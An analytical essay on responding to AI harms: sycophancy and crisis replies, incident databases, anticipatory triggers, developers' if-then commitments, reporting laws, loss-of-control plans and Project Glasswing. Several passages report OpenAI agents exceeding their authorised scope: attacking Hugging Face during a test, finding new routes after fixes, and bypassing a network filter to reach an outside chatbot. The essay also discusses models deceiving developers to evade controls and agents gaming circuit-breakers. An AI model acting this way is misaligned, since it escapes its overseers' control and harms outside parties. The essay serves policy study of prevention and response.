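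Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the answer in the prompt. The team also tried training models on false biology to make the true facts even harder to recover, but this didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

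The main weakness of training a model without dangerous material is that the model can still use the material if someone supplies it. This can be useful to a provider that keeps its model on its own servers, because it could supply a database of the material only to users it trusts.

This kind of prevention requires the developer to forecast, before training begins, which subject will be dangerous, and to identify a set of documents to remove. It is much better suited to knowledge about pathogens than to sycophancy, since no particular set of documents teaches a model to flatter. It also can't fix a model that already exists unless the developer trains a replacement. Other researchers have made some progress on a cheaper version, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one, but O'Brien and colleagues note that those researchers have tested it only on models of up to 500 million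 parameters.

### Harm that has already reached people

By the time OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update, users had been talking to the updated model for a few days, and some may have quit a job or broken off a relationship because of those conversations. The rollback did not help them, and OpenAI's account of it describes no attempt to find them.

Six months later, OpenAI published figures on how many users might be vulnerable to bad replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the Australian Psychological Society's figure of more than 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though some people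 will be in both groups.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The same person can also be counted in more than one week, so multiplying by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total of people.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 0.1% of users show such signs, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates are its best so far and may change a lot.

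Even so, a small failure rate can affect many people in a group this large. If 1% of those 1.2 million people received a harmful reply each week, that would be 12,000 people. Cutting the rate by 65% would still leave 4,200 a week. The 1% is hypothetical, because OpenAI reported how much the rate of undesired replies fell in real use but not the rate itself.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on how the model should respond to people in distress, and retrained the default model accordingly. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates that update to 3 October. ChatGPT also began to offer crisis hotlines more widely, send sensitive conversations to safer models and suggest breaks in long sessions. OpenAI measured the effect on the model's replies in three ways.

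| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Replies that passed an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The improvement is probably real, since all three measures show one, but its size is less certain. OpenAI wrote the guides that define a good reply, trained the model to follow them, and then used them to score it, so the automated results may overstate the improvement. The clinicians used their own judgment and found smaller improvements, although they rated harder conversations and compared the new model with a different baseline. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

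None of these figures measures what happened to the users. A reply can follow every guideline and not help, and a person in crisis may stop using the chatbot because it keeps recommending a hotline. To test whether a future change helps users, OpenAI could introduce it to randomly chosen groups at different times and see whether later signs of crisis become less common in the groups that get it first. This would be difficult because people who leave the service drop out of the data, and it would be wrong to withhold a change already known to protect people.

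The Australian Psychological Society reports that a family alleges ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Before accepting this as a finding, a court would have to examine the full conversations and what else was happening in his life. OpenAI's population estimates can't show whether the allegation is true. If it is, none of the harm to the teenager himself can be undone, though the later improvements may protect other people and a court could award the family compensation.

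### What organisations do after AI incidents

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked at how organisations respond to AI harms in general, not only chatbot distress. They used an AI model, GPT-5-mini, to identify any responses described in 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI incidents. They found responses in 6,893 articles, or 71%.

They then sorted the responses into 32 types, with up to five types per article, which produced 23,994 labels. They started with an existing classification that other researchers had built from 831 measures recommended in 13 published frameworks. About 60% of the labels fitted its categories, such as testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and the other 40% needed new ones.

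The new types of response included switching off a system or feature, limiting where people could use it, lawsuits, government investigations, compensation and market bans. They also included investigating what had gone wrong and supporting the people affected. One new category was denial, where an organisation rejects responsibility or says the harm didn't happen. The frameworks were based on published literature rather than real incidents, which may be why they left out so many of these responses.

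Popchanovska and colleagues didn't measure whether any response worked, so their study doesn't answer the question in its title. The labels are based on news reports, so an incident covered in many articles can be counted many times, while a repair that got little coverage may not be counted at all. The definition of a response is also broad, and in one example, about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, the extracted list of "mitigations" begins with an apology. The researchers checked a random 300 of the classified texts by hand, so most of the labels depend on GPT-5-mini's classification alone.

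How much of the harm can be undone varies widely from case to case. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline had to honour the chatbot's promise, at a cost of US$482. It then suspended the chatbot. Money could repair almost all of that customer's loss. Courts fined lawyers who had filed documents citing invented cases, and a court can strike out a false citation before it affects a judgment. A news company published 77 articles written by an AI model, 41 of which contained factual errors. It could correct the articles, but it couldn't reach everyone who had already read them.

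To learn which remedies work, researchers would need to know when the harm began, when the remedy took effect and how much harm happened in between. In the YouTube Kids case, the company removed more than 50 channels, but the number of children who had already watched the videos would be a better guide than the channel count to how much the removal could still achieve.

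## Do triggers and response plans set in advance work?

In the news reports of AI incidents, organisations mostly improvised their responses after the harm. The committee responsible for Armero planned to meet to agree on how officials would pass on a warning, but the mudflow came two days before the scheduled meeting. To set a trigger, people agree before an emergency on a measurable condition, the action that follows when it is met, where the money comes from and who has to act.

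A trigger set in advance shortens the time spent deciding whether to act, which can otherwise make up much of the delay in responding. It also protects officials from blame for a false alarm, because they can point to the agreed rule. It doesn't help anyone detect a hazard, and it can't make a useless action work.

### Cash before a flood

Humanitarian agencies call this approach anticipatory action, and they have tested it more thoroughly than anyone else. In 2020, United Nations agencies had a plan for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Preparations would begin if a long-range forecast gave a more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. The money would be released if a forecast five days ahead showed the river well above the official danger level.

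The river forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund then released about $5 million, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of some 23,000 households.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the cash with others that the programme had selected but could not pay in time. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on expensive terms, though these effects were modest.

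The missed households were not a random sample, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison group also received no cash from the programme, so the study is good evidence that $53 helps a poor family through a flood, but weaker evidence that the money should arrive before the flood rather than after it. If late money helps at all, early money will have a smaller advantage over late money than over no money.

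A better test gives everyone the same amount and varies only the payment date. The International Rescue Committee ran such a trial in north-eastern Nigeria, paying some households before the floods and others afterwards. It reported in 2023 that those paid early took more steps to protect themselves. A study of Mongolian herders who received cash and veterinary supplies before a severe winter found benefits for some kinds of livestock but not others. The case for acting on a forecast is reasonable but less well established than the case for giving cash.

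The trigger itself worked well in Bangladesh, and several things made that easier. It was a river level anyone could check, and the forecasters gained nothing by reporting a higher or lower one. The money came from an outside fund. A false alarm would have wasted little, because poor households can use $53 whether or not it floods. AI developers who set triggers for themselves have few of these advantages.

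### What AI developers promised

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take stated measures if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. Anthropic published the first large set in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched more dangerous capabilities to stricter safeguards. Other leading companies followed with their own commitments.

The clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. No earlier Claude model had needed those safeguards. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had by then let lapse a 2023 promise to define level 4, including the tests that would give warning of it, before reaching level 3. By May 2025 the policy had general thresholds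 for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a dangerous threshold and the company couldn't be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A careful company that stops training may not make the world any safer if a careless competitor continues.

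Critics replied that other people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that breaking the promise makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. On thezvi's reading, the policy now mainly requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, keep a safety roadmap and give senior people a veto over big advances in capability. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time.

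The argument about competitors is good, but it applied equally in 2023. Anthropic could have promised to pause if named rivals also paused, a weaker promise but one it was more likely to keep. Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic had already reserved the option to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them.

Companies sometimes meet looser goals. Anthropic's roadmap set a January 2027 target for an internal system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. But Anthropic itself judged that the goal was met, and it had commercial reasons to build the system anyway. A promise to stop is a harder test because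 keeping it loses the company money.

### OpenAI at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Its 2025 version called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber attacks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

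OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model rated Critical for cyber attacks. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The trigger therefore changed how OpenAI released the model but delayed the release by weeks at most.

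"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a trigger of this kind because it lets a company start taking precautions before the evidence is conclusive. The restart was the weak point, because OpenAI both wrote the safeguards and judged them adequate while it had a valuable product waiting. It had also announced in mid-August that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the standard was changing as the model approached it.

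OpenAI did stop work that was important to its business. After the attack on Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

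On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the best example of prevention in OpenAI's record, because the company acted on a test result before the public had the model.

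The two pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. But both came after agents had already got out, so they are closer to after-the-fact responses than to the advance commitments in the frameworks. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That depends on judgement rather than a measurable condition, and a similar judgement in July led OpenAI to restart cyber tests shortly before the agents got out again. A trigger needs a condition for ending the action as much as one for starting it, such as a set number of attempts by an outside team to get through the repaired barrier.

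Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model, from November to January, and assigned more than 100 additional staff to safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. He called a six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

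That delay seems at odds with the argument Anthropic gave in February and with its prospectus for investors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as accepting outside evaluators but ruling out any other slowdown unless the whole industry joins in. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks six weeks is about as long as one company can delay alone. Industry agreement is only partial. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

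### A threshold inside the margin of error

One of Anthropic's remaining triggers shows how hard it is to tell whether a condition has been met. Under the company's policy, the threshold is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The worry is that models will help build their successors so quickly that safety work and outside oversight can't keep up.

Anthropic measures the pace of improvement with an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The company plots its best models' scores against time and compares the slope since October 2025 with the earlier slope. If the recent slope is twice as steep, capabilities are improving twice as fast.

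METR, which measures what AI agents can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining this question. It estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's report at length. Several assessments of the threshold appeared within a week.

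| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR, on Anthropic's research as a whole | About 1.9 times |
| 5 November | METR, on Anthropic's models of mid-July | Risk was low, but they had plausibly crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met, but "this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus | Threshold met, because of what it expects from future models |

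The judgement on the July models comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). If METR is right, almost four months passed between the crossing and Anthropic's announcement. METR already had limited confidence in Anthropic's own assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

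Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. thezvi disagrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2. The model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes about its tests, gives a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 results were 2 or more. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling, so it can be met before a doubling happens.

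More data would narrow the interval, but would not settle whether the threshold covers the total speed-up or only AI's contribution. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7. On that estimate, the threshold is some way off if it covers only AI's contribution, but has almost been reached if it covers the total.

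The estimate also depends on which models it includes. An earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Those models should count, since Anthropic's researchers were already using them. An assessment that covers only the model about to be released can miss a stronger one that is speeding up work inside the company.

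METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. A yearly average can also understate the current pace. If the pace rose steadily over the year from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate, the average would be 1.9, but the pace at the end of the year would already be far above the threshold. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that it has failed to identify significant accelerations until after they had occurred.

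### Why surveys and code counts don't settle it

The index lags, so a quicker measure would help, such as how much faster the staff work. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a 12-fold speedup on individual tasks doesn't mean the whole company speeds up 12-fold.

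Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had observed a fourfold productivity gain and argued that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that speeding up staff work 40-fold would far more than double progress, and guessed that about fivefold would be enough. In the autumn, staff reported 12-fold gains, probably with some exaggeration, and progress had nearly doubled. These figures suggest that Anthropic's estimate was much too high, unless most of the acceleration had causes other than AI, which METR thinks unlikely.

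Counting code is another possibility. A July analysis by METR (2026) starts from the finding that Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code on average as before. Researchers also do other work, such as choosing experiments, and they write more code partly because it has become cheaper. The analysis therefore estimates the overall gain in a researcher's productivity, U, from

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

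Here β is the share of research time that coding took before AI, g is how much AI speeds up coding, and σ measures how easily coding can replace other work. The increase in code is M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1).

Suppose coding once took a third of the time. With M at 8, U is 2 when σ is 2, and it also approaches 2 as σ approaches 1. If coding is a poor substitute for other work and σ is 0.5, U is still 1.9. The result depends much more on β. If coding took half the time, U would be about 2.8 when σ is close to 1. The calculation assumes that the additional code is as useful as the old. Even a reliable value of U would not give the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and faster researchers may wait longer for their experiments.

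### When a trigger should fire

The threshold is meant to give early warning, so there is little reason to wait until a doubling is more likely than not. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution with a break-even probability of 5% is worth taking once the probability of a doubling exceeds 5%. The 32 refits out of 100 aren't quite a 32% probability, because they reflect only the uncertainty in fitting the trend, but they are no reason to treat the threshold as unmet.

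A better rule would tie different actions to different parts of the interval. Less burdensome measures, such as tighter security and more frequent outside reviews, could begin when the upper end of the estimate passes 2. More burdensome ones, such as a limit on using AI for research, could wait until the central estimate passes 2. With either METR's interval or Anthropic's, the less burdensome measures would already be in force, and the argument over 1.88 and 2 would affect only the more burdensome ones.

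It also matters who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. thezvi suspects that Anthropic may have weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below the threshold. The suspicion is based on METR having tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research. This is thin evidence, since a model can lose some ability during training for many reasons. But such suspicions are hard to dispel as long as the developer builds the model, measures it and stands to lose if it crosses the threshold.

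Outside review has only partly solved this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

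The dispute may also matter less than its intensity suggests. If thezvi is right about the current policy, crossing the threshold leads mostly to more analysis and review by senior people, without any particular slowdown. The Bangladesh plan, by contrast, specified a payment for each household. Amodei has since proposed laws that would give such thresholds real consequences by letting regulators block the training or release of a model whose risk they consider unacceptable.

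### What an incident report sets in motion

Existing laws mostly require developers to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

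| Place | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

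Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, nine days after the attack began. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July and a 15-day one on 4 August. The agents had gained most of their eventual access in less than 13 hours, so no report under these rules could have helped to stop them.

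Some serious events may not qualify. California's definition covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could disagree about whether the exception applies.

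Reporting an incident also triggers few further obligations. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries every year, but the law doesn't require the developer to suspend the model or the office to investigate each case. Under the EU code, the developer has to send updates until the incident is resolved, then a final report. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but this isn't automatic. New York's deadline doesn't trigger an automatic shutdown either. These rules should help regulators learn from one incident before the next, but they leave the response to be worked out during the emergency.

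Mengesha proposes a public registry to deal with that. An authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps, such as a developer's plan that relies on a cloud provider cutting off customers when the provider's own plan does not include this. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

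Companies have reason to resist publishing their triggers, since doing so limits their freedom later. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which people stop contributing to a shared defence when they don't know exactly where the catastrophic threshold lies. Publishing everyone's plans might help by making each participant more confident that the others will act. But a bond works only if somebody can determine whether the trigger has been met, and people would probably often disagree about that, as they did over Anthropic's doubling threshold. The registry would work best for conditions that outsiders can see, such as a stolen model appearing on a public website.

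### Plans for loss of control

Most developers' plans focus on preventing loss of control. In 2025, researchers began to publish plans for what to do after it happens. Somani and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set out how governments and companies could prepare to coordinate an emergency response. Their colleague Michael Vermeer examined last resorts, including shutting down the global internet and detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics.

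An emergency plan also needs a way to tell how serious an incident is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found that existing definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can recover from it. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, how much harm the event does and how hard it is to interrupt. The second scale is close to the idea of a recoverable share.

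From these they derive three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult and expensive to contain, though possible. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues separate deviations from the other two using an economic damage threshold that the US government applies to national-level emergencies. The July attack on Hugging Face was a deviation by that measure. They warn that calling deviations loss of control could make people sceptical of the term before a serious case occurs.

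On a scale based on damage, an incident that doubles every few hours looks like a deviation for most of its course, so a response plan should also consider how fast the incident is spreading and whether anyone has managed to interrupt it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the right response depends on whether the incident is an accident or involves an AI system that is deliberately working against people. One example of an accident is trading systems reacting to each other too fast for humans to follow, which should stop when someone breaks the link between them. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor, suit this case. If a system adapts to each countermeasure, responders should instead escalate according to a plan, with people authorising each step. Gruetzemacher defines three severity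 classes for both kinds of incident.

| Severity | Accident: circuit-breakers | Adversarial system: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and industrial production |

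After containing a system, people still have to remove the threat before they switch everything back on. Otherwise a copy hidden on another machine can restart the incident.

The agents in the July attack don't fit either column well. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of a test, which makes it look like an accident. The recommended response would then have been a circuit-breaker with a quick reset. OpenAI did roughly that in early July when it closed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests, but the agents found new routes. A system doesn't have to be hostile to adapt to a countermeasure, so until tests show otherwise, it would be safer to assume that the system behind an incident may adapt.

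Circuit-breakers can also make a crisis worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, which helped trigger the closure, and regulators suspended the rule within a week of its first use. Similarly, an AI agent that learns that a certain level of activity will end its run might hurry to finish or stay just below that level. Designers could check for this in a simulation before relying on the breaker.

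### The damage a shutdown would do

The severe measures in these plans would harm many people. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A deliberate shutdown of a national network would affect far more machines. Cutting off electricity would threaten water supplies, refrigerated medicine and patients on life support, and could also disable the communications that people need to coordinate the response.

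The break-even calculation shows when this could be justified. Suppose an uncontained incident would do 100 units of damage, a network shutdown would do 10, and the shutdown has a 50% chance of working. Ordering the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20%. If hospitals and utilities could keep running without the network, reducing the shutdown's damage to 4 units, the threshold would fall to 8%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues for investing in resilience because it would make leaders more willing to use a drastic measure when they need it.

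The estimates for the most extreme measures are too uncertain for such a calculation to settle much. Shutting off electricity across a continent could kill enormous numbers of people, and nobody knows whether it would stop an AI system that had spread to places with their own power. Most planning effort should go into the mild measures, which can be automatic because a false alarm does little harm. Severe measures should require strong evidence and a decision by a named authority.

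Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, but officials would have to establish whether an incident was real and adversarial before choosing a column in the table. *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes a RAND exercise on this problem. Participants played senior US officials responding to large cyber attacks of unclear origin, which turned out to involve AI systems outside anyone's control. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they thought a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI was responsible.

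A tabletop exercise can reveal a missing authority or phone number, but not whether a switch works. Developers could test that by having an outside team start a harmless imitation of a runaway agent without warning and recording how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and cut it off. After its alert in July, UK AISI needed less than an hour to end its runs and isolate the machines, but by then the agent had been working on its attack for 34 hours. A drill timed from the alert would have missed nearly all of that delay.

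## Can defences be built before a dangerous capability spreads?

Drills and triggers can save hours or days once an incident has begun. The first developer to build a model with a dangerous capability may be able to give defenders months to prepare by keeping the model out of general use. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company let selected organisations use it first, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

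### How long the interval lasts

The time for prevention starts when the first model with a dangerous capability is built and lasts until people who would misuse it can get a similar model. This period has no clear end because capabilities spread in stages. A rival may match the first model but keep its own version private. Someone may then release a hosted model whose filters block most harmful requests. The period ends at the latest when a developer publishes an open-weight model with the capability, because nobody can recall the copies. It could also end at any time if someone stole the original model's parameters.

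Most estimates of the interval measure how far open-weight models trail the best models. By mid-2026, researchers who used common benchmarks put this lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated about three months in October 2025, which matches the low end of that range. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one index, then measures how long open-weight models take to reach a score that the best model reached earlier. For software security, a lag measured only on hacking tasks would be a better guide, because a model can match another's overall score and still be much worse at hacking.

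Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Defenders can't count on any of these figures. The next open-weight model could arrive sooner than the past average, and an attacker may need only one skill that the benchmarks barely cover. The interval could also grow if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models.

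The defenders' head start may also have been shorter from the start than it looked. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If Anthropic is right, defenders had a head start on the hardest attacks but little or none on the easier ones.

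By mid-October, six months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI also had a powerful model for this work, though it too had kept its model private. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes how the model searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It produced 948 working attacks that turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine, at about $1,279 each.

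### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what defenders can do before a dangerous capability spreads. It describes a chain from AI to harm in which someone develops a capability, others gain access to it, one of them uses it harmfully, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows.

Developers and regulators usually work on the first two links, for example by limiting who can use a model. Adaptation works on the other three, on the assumption that the capability will spread. People can make harmful use harder or less attractive (which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage when it succeeds (remedy).

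One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, fake emails tailored to particular employees. The criminal wants to steal weapon designs from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state. To make the attack harder to start, the company can hide its employees' names and contact details. As a defence, it can train them to spot fake emails and let only a few people open the designs, and only with colleagues' approval. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents the company has placed on its servers can mislead the buyer. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten know-how to use the designs.

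Some of these measures protect the company much less than they seem to. Suppose the criminal sends 1,000 messages and each has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, so that at least one is almost certain to work. If hiding contact details halves the number of messages and training halves the success rate, the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one is still 92%. When a single stolen password is enough to get the designs, the company gains more from also requiring a colleague's approval, because one successful message then no longer gives the criminal access.

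If the break-in counts as the onset, avoidance and defence are prevention, and remedy is treatment. But the company has to plant its false documents before the theft, so even the remedy depends on preparation during the interval. Bernardi and colleagues offer their framework as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how well each measure works. They also recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

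### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the largest test of this idea so far. At the launch on 7 April, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

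By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's later figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities found between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about another 5,500 by October.

Less information is available about the partners' repairs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, based on data from only 33 organisations. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws, but one patch can fix several flaws, and a company that repairs its own servers may never publish a patch. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because most partners are missing from the survey. But the partners with the most to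 report may have been the most likely to respond, so the real multiple could be smaller.

The record for open-source software is easier to check because Anthropic publishes a running count of vulnerability reports and fixes. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest figures come from Anthropic (2026).

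| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,587 (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Fixes installed by users | No count | No count |

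Most candidate flaws are still unchecked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94%, but Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody else has already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code.

Maintainers have been less impressed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Those reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so the results don't directly contradict the 94% figure. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has criticised Glasswing since it began.

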